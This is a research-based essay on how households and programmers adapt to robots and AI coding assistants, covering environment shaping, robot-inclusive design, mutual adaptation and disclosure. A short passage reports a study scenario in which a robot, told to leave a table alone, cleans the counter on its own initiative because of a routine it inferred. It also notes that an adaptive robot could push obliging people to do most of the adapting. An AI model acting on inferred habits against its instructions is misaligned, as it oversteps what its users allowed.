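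People can keep up habits they adopted for a robot long after forgetting the reason. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, found a similar pattern in the files of instructions people keep for an AI coding assistant. The study tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects and found that the number in a file more than triples over its lifetime. Adding an instruction is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing why somebody added it. Chakrabarti estimates that the chance of recovering that reason halves about every three revisions, so 74.5 per cent of instructions are never deleted unless the whole file is rewritten. In one experiment with artificial tasks, writing the reason beside each instruction almost stopped the files from growing beyond what was needed. A household with a new robot might likewise benefit from asking why it still lifts the cables off the floor.

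Some programmers also rearrange their working day. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, a 2026 survey of developers, quotes a programmer who used to do one thing at a time and now does other work while the AI is busy. Others were clearly pleased with the trade-off, including one who could start work on an unfamiliar program within 30 minutes instead of several days.

Researchers on "bidirectional" alignment want people and AI systems to adapt to each other. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, want people to be able to question AI systems as well as steer them. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports that letting both sides adapt made a system 23 per cent more robust in unfamiliar situations, but the experiment used computer programs in place of people, so it can't show how tiring or unwelcome people would find the adapting. The paper also raises the question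 of how far an AI system should be allowed to shape human behaviour. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) also calls for people and models to develop together, and warns of new asymmetries between them. Both sides could adapt without sharing the work fairly, so the four tests would still apply.

The comparison with cleaning robots fails in several ways. Much of what people write for a language model is information that only they have, such as which version of a program their team uses. The model's maker couldn't supply that, so it is hardly unfair to ask the user for it. An instruction not to invent functions that don't exist is more like lifting a cable out of a robot's way, because it makes up for a fault in the model.

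An agent can also do some of the adapting. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents now draft the instruction files on request, leaving people to add what isn't written down anywhere. It also finds that making a project suitable for agents is largely the same as making it reproducible, which its owners should have wanted anyway. Clearing away magazines for a robot vacuum cleaner is similar, except that the vacuum can't help. An agent's help doesn't always reduce the work, though. In another of Chakrabarti's experiments, the most capable model ended up with nearly seven times as many instructions as the tasks called for. Recording its reasons roughly halved the number, but left it at more than three times what was needed.

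Professional programmers are usually paid for the time they spend on this work. They can also quickly copy a useful file to the next project, or restore an old version if a change turns out badly. But the household has to lift the cables again the next day, and the family with the mower can't put back the stump it removed.

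## Can the adapting be divided on purpose?

Most households in the field studies adapted by trial and error, one problem at a time. A household could instead compare several changes before making any, and leave part of the adapting to the robot, the builder or the maker.

### Choosing from a list

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a way to make this choice. In its main example, a robot pushes a box across a room as fast as it can. The robot's makers didn't think about rugs, so it pushes the box over one and dirties the rug. This is a specification failure, since a more skilful robot with the same goal would dirty the rug too.

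Researchers usually try to correct the robot, for example by letting people disapprove of its actions until it learns. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that a robot may have no way to represent a rug, and that its maker may have to take it out of service to change and retest it. If the rug covers the whole floor, learning will not help. But the owner can cover or move the rug, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call *environment shaping*.

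The robot plans with a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task that takes many steps. In each state *s*, such as a position in the room, the robot chooses an action. A policy *π* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from following it:

*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*, *π*(*s*)) + Σ *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s*′) *V*(*s*′)

*R* is the reward for the action, *T* is the probability that it leads to state *s*′, and the sum is over every possible next state. Because each action takes time, the best policy under this calculation, which doesn't include rugs, is the one that gets the box to its goal fastest on average.

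The person has a list of possible changes to the room, each with a cost *C*, and estimates the harm *N* that the robot does. Cost and harm have to be in the same units. The value of a change *ω* to the person is the harm it prevents minus its cost:

*U*(*ω*) = (*N* before − *N* after) − *C*(*ω*)

There are also two limits. The *slack* is how much worse the robot may do at its own task after a change, and the *tolerance* is how much harm the person will put up with. The method then works like this:

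1. The robot plans its best route and shows the person some sample runs.
2. The person estimates the harm, and stops if it is within the tolerance.
3. Otherwise, the person tries the change with the highest *U*, or stops if doing nothing scores highest.
4. The robot plans again for the changed room. If it can't finish its task within the slack, the person undoes the change.
5. They go through the rest of the list in the same way. If nothing brings the harm within the tolerance, they keep the arrangement that did the least harm.

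The person and the robot share a map, so they can try out changes there before anyone moves the furniture.

Suppose a robot pushes a laundry basket to the washing machine every day. On the way, it dirties a rug, which takes 10 minutes a week to clean, and passes close to a vase. The family considers the risk to the vase as bad as 4 minutes of work a week. The family will tolerate harm equal to 2 minutes of work a week and will let the robot's 20-second trip take up to 5 seconds longer.

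| Change | Harm left (minutes a week) | Cost (minutes a week) | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the rug away | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Move the vase to a corner | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Cover the rug | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Cover the rug and move the vase | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Block that side of the room with chairs | 0 | 2 | 12 |

Taking the rug away has a penalty of 8 because the family likes it. Blocking the way with chairs scores highest, so the family tries that first. The robot then finds that the detour adds 12 seconds to its trip, more than the slack allows. The family takes the chairs off the map and tries covering the rug and moving the vase. This prevents all the harm without changing the robot's route, so the search ends.

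If the family had allowed 15 seconds of slack, it could have kept the chairs and saved itself 2 minutes a week, while the robot took longer. The slack is the robot's share of the adapting, though the household has to put up with the slower cleaning. With no slack, the household does all the adapting. The maker does none, because the list contains only changes to the room. The family never finds out whether teaching the robot about rugs would have cost the maker less than all its customers spend on covers.

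The method can also hide a fault well. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a change *policy-preserving* if the robot behaves exactly as it did before, as it does with a covered rug. This guarantees that the robot can still do its job, but the robot will also dirty the rug when the cover is in the wash. The shared map could help, because it records what the household changed. If families agreed to send these records to the maker, its engineers would learn how many people cover their rugs.

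### What the simulations and the survey found

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method in a simulated room of 15 by 15 squares with 24 possible changes. The penalty was 5 for dirtying the rug or knocking over the vase and 1 for moving the vase. The robot had no slack. After at most five sample runs, the method found a change that prevented the harm without altering the robot's route. It did about as well when it first discarded similar options and tried only three, which halved the number of changes it had to evaluate.

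They compared this with a robot that received feedback on its actions. Feedback alone achieved almost nothing, because the robot replaced each action people disapproved of with another that could be just as bad. A robot that learned to generalise from the feedback did better, but still caused more harm than the one in the rearranged room.

In a second simulation, a car drove over potholes, and the city could fill them or lower the speed limit. The researchers varied the slack and the tolerance from 0 to 25 per cent. Giving the car more slack reduced the harm most, which is some evidence for making the machine do some of the adapting. They also tried up to 300 cars at once. The city has to fill a pothole only once for all the cars, whereas people would have to give feedback to each car separately.

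These simulations used a known number for the harm, but a family has to estimate it and might not know that the robot is scratching the floor under the bed. The method also excludes harm that threatens anyone's safety.

To find out whether people would make such changes, the researchers surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about a household robot and analysed 180 valid responses. In one example, the robot sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. About 77 per cent of respondents would tolerate this kind of harm, and 74 per cent would put up a protective sheet. Of those willing to put one up, 64 per cent, or about 48 per cent of all respondents, would pay $10 for it if the maker didn't supply it.

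The survey respondents were only imagining a robot, and a sheet has to be put up only once. Fink and colleagues studied households in Lausanne that used real robots and had to repeat some of the work for every run. They found that these households generally disliked adjusting their homes. The survey is probably a better guide to how people feel about one-off fixes than about daily tidying.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), an overview by Saisubramanian and colleagues, compares shaping with methods that change only the robot. Some of these penalise the robot for altering its surroundings, which requires nothing of the household but may also discourage changes that nobody minds. Others penalise it for becoming less able to do other tasks. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein did not settle whether people would agree with the method's choices or how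 it could find useful changes by itself among a very large number. Nobody seems to have tried the method since with a real robot in people's homes.

### Rooms that suit a robot

Architects could make some of these changes before anyone moves in. Elara, Rojas and Chua (2014), in *Design principles for robot inclusive spaces*, argue that researchers have put great effort into designing robots and little into designing places for them. They propose four principles:

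- *Observability*: the robot can sense what it needs to. iRobot, for example, warns in its *General FAQs* that a Roomba may refuse to cross some dark floors because its sensors mistake them for a drop. No setting corrects this, but a paler floor would.
- *Accessibility*: the robot can get where it needs to go, without steps or thresholds in its way.
- *Activity*: people and robots can share the space without obstructing one another, for instance by using it at different times.
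- *Safety*: the space protects the robot as well as the people, with guarded edges and somewhere to charge.

Elara and colleagues derived these principles from a case study of a Roomba and assessed them in the same paper. One kind of robot is a narrow basis for rules about interiors, since a humanoid would need different things from a room.

The principles grew out of a project to have a robot carry laboratory samples around a hospital in Singapore, which Mohan, Rojas and colleagues (2013) describe in *Design Principles for Robot Inclusive Spaces*. That paper includes a fifth principle, *manipulability*, which requires handles and other objects that a robot can reach and grasp. This principle is missing from the later list, presumably because a Roomba has no arm.

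The hospital's robot navigated by sonar, and smooth surfaces can reflect the sound away, making the robot lose track of a wall. Mohan and colleagues recommended non-reflective finishes instead of better sensors. They acknowledged that somebody still had to compare the robot's performance before and after such changes.

Researchers at the same university later held a contest for teams to redesign the space instead of the robot. Elara, Tan and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Designing the robot inclusive space challenge*. The researchers also worked out how to audit a building. In *Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments*, Ng, Yeo and colleagues (2022) sent a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that someone steers from a distance, around four parts of their campus and recorded 65 failures. They rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how severe,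 how frequent and how hard to detect it was, then multiplied the ratings. In the worst failure, which scored 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 out of a possible 125, the robot fell flat beside a table whose thin edge it could hardly sense.

Furniture accounted for 25 of the failures, including nine from office chairs. Ng and colleagues blame "poor furniture design", but also say that the robot's sensors have trouble with thin objects. A building manager can use an audit like this to see where robots will get stuck, but it can make a fault in the robot look like a problem with chairs that presumably work well for people.

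Because physical audits are slow and expensive, *Enhancing Robot Inclusivity in the Built Environment* (Ezhilarasu, Pey and colleagues, 2024) uses digital twins, or virtual copies of a place, to check whether the place follows the guidelines.

All of these guidelines depend on the robot's sensors. A laser can pass through a glass door, while ultrasound usually detects it. Walls last for decades and robots for a few years, so a finish that an architect chose for one robot may be useless to the next.

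### Robot-friendly buildings

Companies have begun to advertise buildings as suitable for robots. *Robot Friendly Building*, a certificate from the testing company UL Solutions, covers a Hyundai Motor site in Seoul from April 2026 to April 2028. UL checked the site's wireless connections, its network and how robots move around the building. The certificate gives no measurements, and UL describes its verification as confirming a marketing claim.

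The South Korean government has a larger plan to develop indoor maps for robots, a platform to control them, and standards for certifying buildings, according to Asia Business Daily's *Comfortable Coexistence for Humans and Robots... Government Advances Building Technologies*, published in May 2025. In China, the technology company Beyondsoft had its Beijing office assessed ahead of national standards, according to the company's *Operationalizing the Robot-Friendly Building Standard*.

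Some schemes involve homes. Three companies connected the lifts in a Fukuoka apartment block to mobile robots that could deliver parcels, take out rubbish and carry heavy items, in a trial due to run until January 2026 (*Mitsubishi Electric Building Solutions Tests Elevator–Robot Integration in Fukuoka Apartments*, Daily Engineering & Construction News, 2025). In March 2026, Biometric Update reported that the security company Suprema and two Hyundai businesses plan residential buildings that robots can move through easily (*Suprema to program AI security systems for robots in residential buildings*).

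These schemes mainly help a robot get to the front door. A robot vacuum cleaner already in the flat has little use for a lift it can call, and it will still jam on a phone charger. A developer who installs such a system will probably recover the money through prices or rents, so residents without a robot would help to pay for it.

Robot developers in Beijing are doing the reverse. Trainers are teaching robots to wash cups, make beds and clean rooms in two flats designed for people, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Robots Move into Talent Apartments in Beijing* (2026). If this works, the robots will need fewer special buildings.

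### Do the same features help wheelchair users?

Mohan and colleagues based their accessibility principle partly on American rules on access for disabled people, which require level floors, doorways with room to manoeuvre and doors that open without a firm grip.

In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, Sørensen, Johannesen and colleagues (2025) asked nine people in Norway about EVE, a wheeled humanoid made by 1X. A hidden operator controlled the robot as it fetched drinks and picked things up in a hospital room furnished as a flat. All nine said their homes were already wheelchair accessible and that the robot could move around in them. One participant thought wheels would suit such homes better than legs. EVE never visited the homes, so the study did not test these claims.

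A home that suits a wheelchair is likely to suit a wheeled robot. The reverse is less reliable, because a robot vacuum cleaner can get through gaps far too narrow for a wheelchair. A wheelchair user may therefore be unable to live in a home that a sales brochure calls "robot-friendly".

Features that help disabled people sometimes get in a robot's way. In the Singapore hospital, raised floor markings for people with poor sight lay across the robot's path. Mohan and colleagues recommended keeping the markings and the robot's route apart. This is reasonable if the robot takes the detour, but much less so if the people who rely on the markings have to.

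Software can look for a layout that suits both people and robots. Zhi, Yu and Lien (2020), in *Designing Human-Robot Coexistence Space*, wrote a program that arranges furniture to fit people's preferences while leaving room for a self-driving wheelchair. It takes three to five minutes on average. This partly answers Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's question about finding useful changes automatically, though a person still has to move the furniture.

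### A robot that leads or yields

A person and a robot can also adapt to each other while they work. The roboticist Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues studied this with a person and a robot carrying a table together. The pair can turn the table clockwise or anticlockwise, but they make no progress while they pull in different directions.

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models a person carrying a table with a robot. When the two disagree about direction, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. The person's *adaptability*, *α*, measures how inclined they are to switch. The model also assumes that people respond only to the last few steps, because they have little time to think while carrying the table.

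The robot doesn't know *α* at first, so it has to estimate it from what the person does. Suppose that half of all people switch with probability 0.9 when the robot insists, and the other half with probability 0.1. The robot's direction would save 10 seconds, but each attempt to insist costs 3. The first attempt succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

so it saves 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 seconds on average, and the robot leads. If the person doesn't switch, the probability that they are one of the adaptable half falls to

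(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1.

A second attempt would succeed with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and lose 1.2 seconds on average, so the robot yields. The researchers' robot does a more elaborate version of this calculation, looking several moves ahead.

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises experiments on carrying objects, on people and robots moving around each other, and on *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a robot control a machine together. Teams performed significantly better with a robot that sometimes led than with one that always adapted to the person, largely because many people were willing to follow it. People trusted the two robots about equally. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the same model of the person to shared autonomy.

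This is good evidence that a robot needn't always give way. But the robot has to be right about which direction is better, and that is easier to judge with a table than with the layout of somebody's living room. The model's short memory is also better suited to a task that takes minutes than to habits that last years.

A home robot that worked this way could be unfair too. It would insist on its own way with people who tend to give in and yield to people who don't, so the most obliging member of the family would do most of the adapting.

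It might also mistake giving in for agreement. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) tests household robots that act without being asked, with a language model playing the person. In one example, the robot has moved a laptop to the sofa, and the simulated person can correct the robot, go along with the move or skip what they had planned. The model's instructions are to minimise the person's effort. Real people probably minimise effort too, so a laptop that stays on the sofa may only show that moving it back seemed like too much trouble.

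### What a maker could disclose

Buyers could decide how much adapting they are willing to do if makers told them what to expect. A maker could print something like this on the box:

| Information | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Conditions required | Sills under 2 cm, 10 cm of space under furniture, no loose cables, no very dark floors |
| Preparation before each run | 4 minutes in a typical home, 12 or more in one home in ten |
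| Rescues per week, with daily runs | 1 after preparation, 5 without it |
| Where the maker tested it | 60 homes, 25 of them with children or pets |

iRobot's warning about dark floors already does some of this. It would be more useful beside the price than in a list of frequently asked questions.

The maker should give both rescue figures, because one rescue a week is less impressive if it depends on 4 minutes of tidying a day. The robot can count its own rescues, but only a trial in people's homes can measure the preparation.

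The choice of homes also matters. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested language models that direct a simulated household robot. One, Gemma, completed 60 per cent of tasks in the main house but only 42 per cent of the same mix of tasks in ten other homes. A maker that tested its robot in a single show flat could publish an accurate success rate that would mislead most buyers.

Buyers also can't work out these numbers from a list of sensors. In RTINGS' tests, Lanctot found that the Roomba i4 got around furniture very well despite its fairly simple mapping system, because it moved slowly and carefully.

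Makers would have an incentive to test in tidy homes, so an independent laboratory should choose the homes. Even an honest label would satisfy only one of the tests of fairness, the one about telling the buyer, and the household would still have to lift the cables.

### What a robot could ask first

A robot could check with people before it relies on something they do. *REX* (2024) shows why this matters. In one scenario participants read, a user asks a robot to clean the kitchen table, but someone else has told it to leave the table alone. The robot cleans the counter instead, because it has noticed that the user usually cleans it before dinner. Participants disliked this, and one called it "creepy" and wondered how the robot had learned the routine.

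A cleaning robot that detected clear floors every morning at nine could likewise message its owner before relying on this pattern: "The floor is usually clear at nine. Should I clean then?" The owner might reply that the floor is clear only because the children are at their grandmother's this week.

Robots can already ask this kind of question. *OntoPlan* (2026), a planning system for robots, often asks for clarification when it can't carry out an instruction. When it was told to fetch a chair from a kitchen that had none, it asked where else it might find one.

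The answer can also go out of date. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), families who tried a robot at home ran into trouble when someone moved the charging dock or blocked a hallway. Four families lost time with the robot because it failed to dock and its battery ran out without anyone noticing. In one of these homes, a closed door also led the robot to misjudge how messy the floor was. A robot should therefore check that the dock is still in place while it has enough charge to call for help.

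Answering too many questions would become a chore. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), which draws on interviews about robotic furniture for older people, recommends asking for confirmation before risky movements and making the robot easy to pause or override. A cleaning robot might only need to ask before the household makes a change that is hard to undo. If the robot keeps getting stuck at a door sill, for example, its app could offer to skip that room, or show the owner a ramp or a newer model that can climb the sill, before anyone removes the sill.

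The robot could also ask about changes the household made long ago. After a software update that improves how it handles cables, it could suggest one run with the cables left on the floor while somebody is home. If it gets through, the family can stop lifting them. If it jams, someone is there to free it, and the maker receives an error report it would otherwise have missed.
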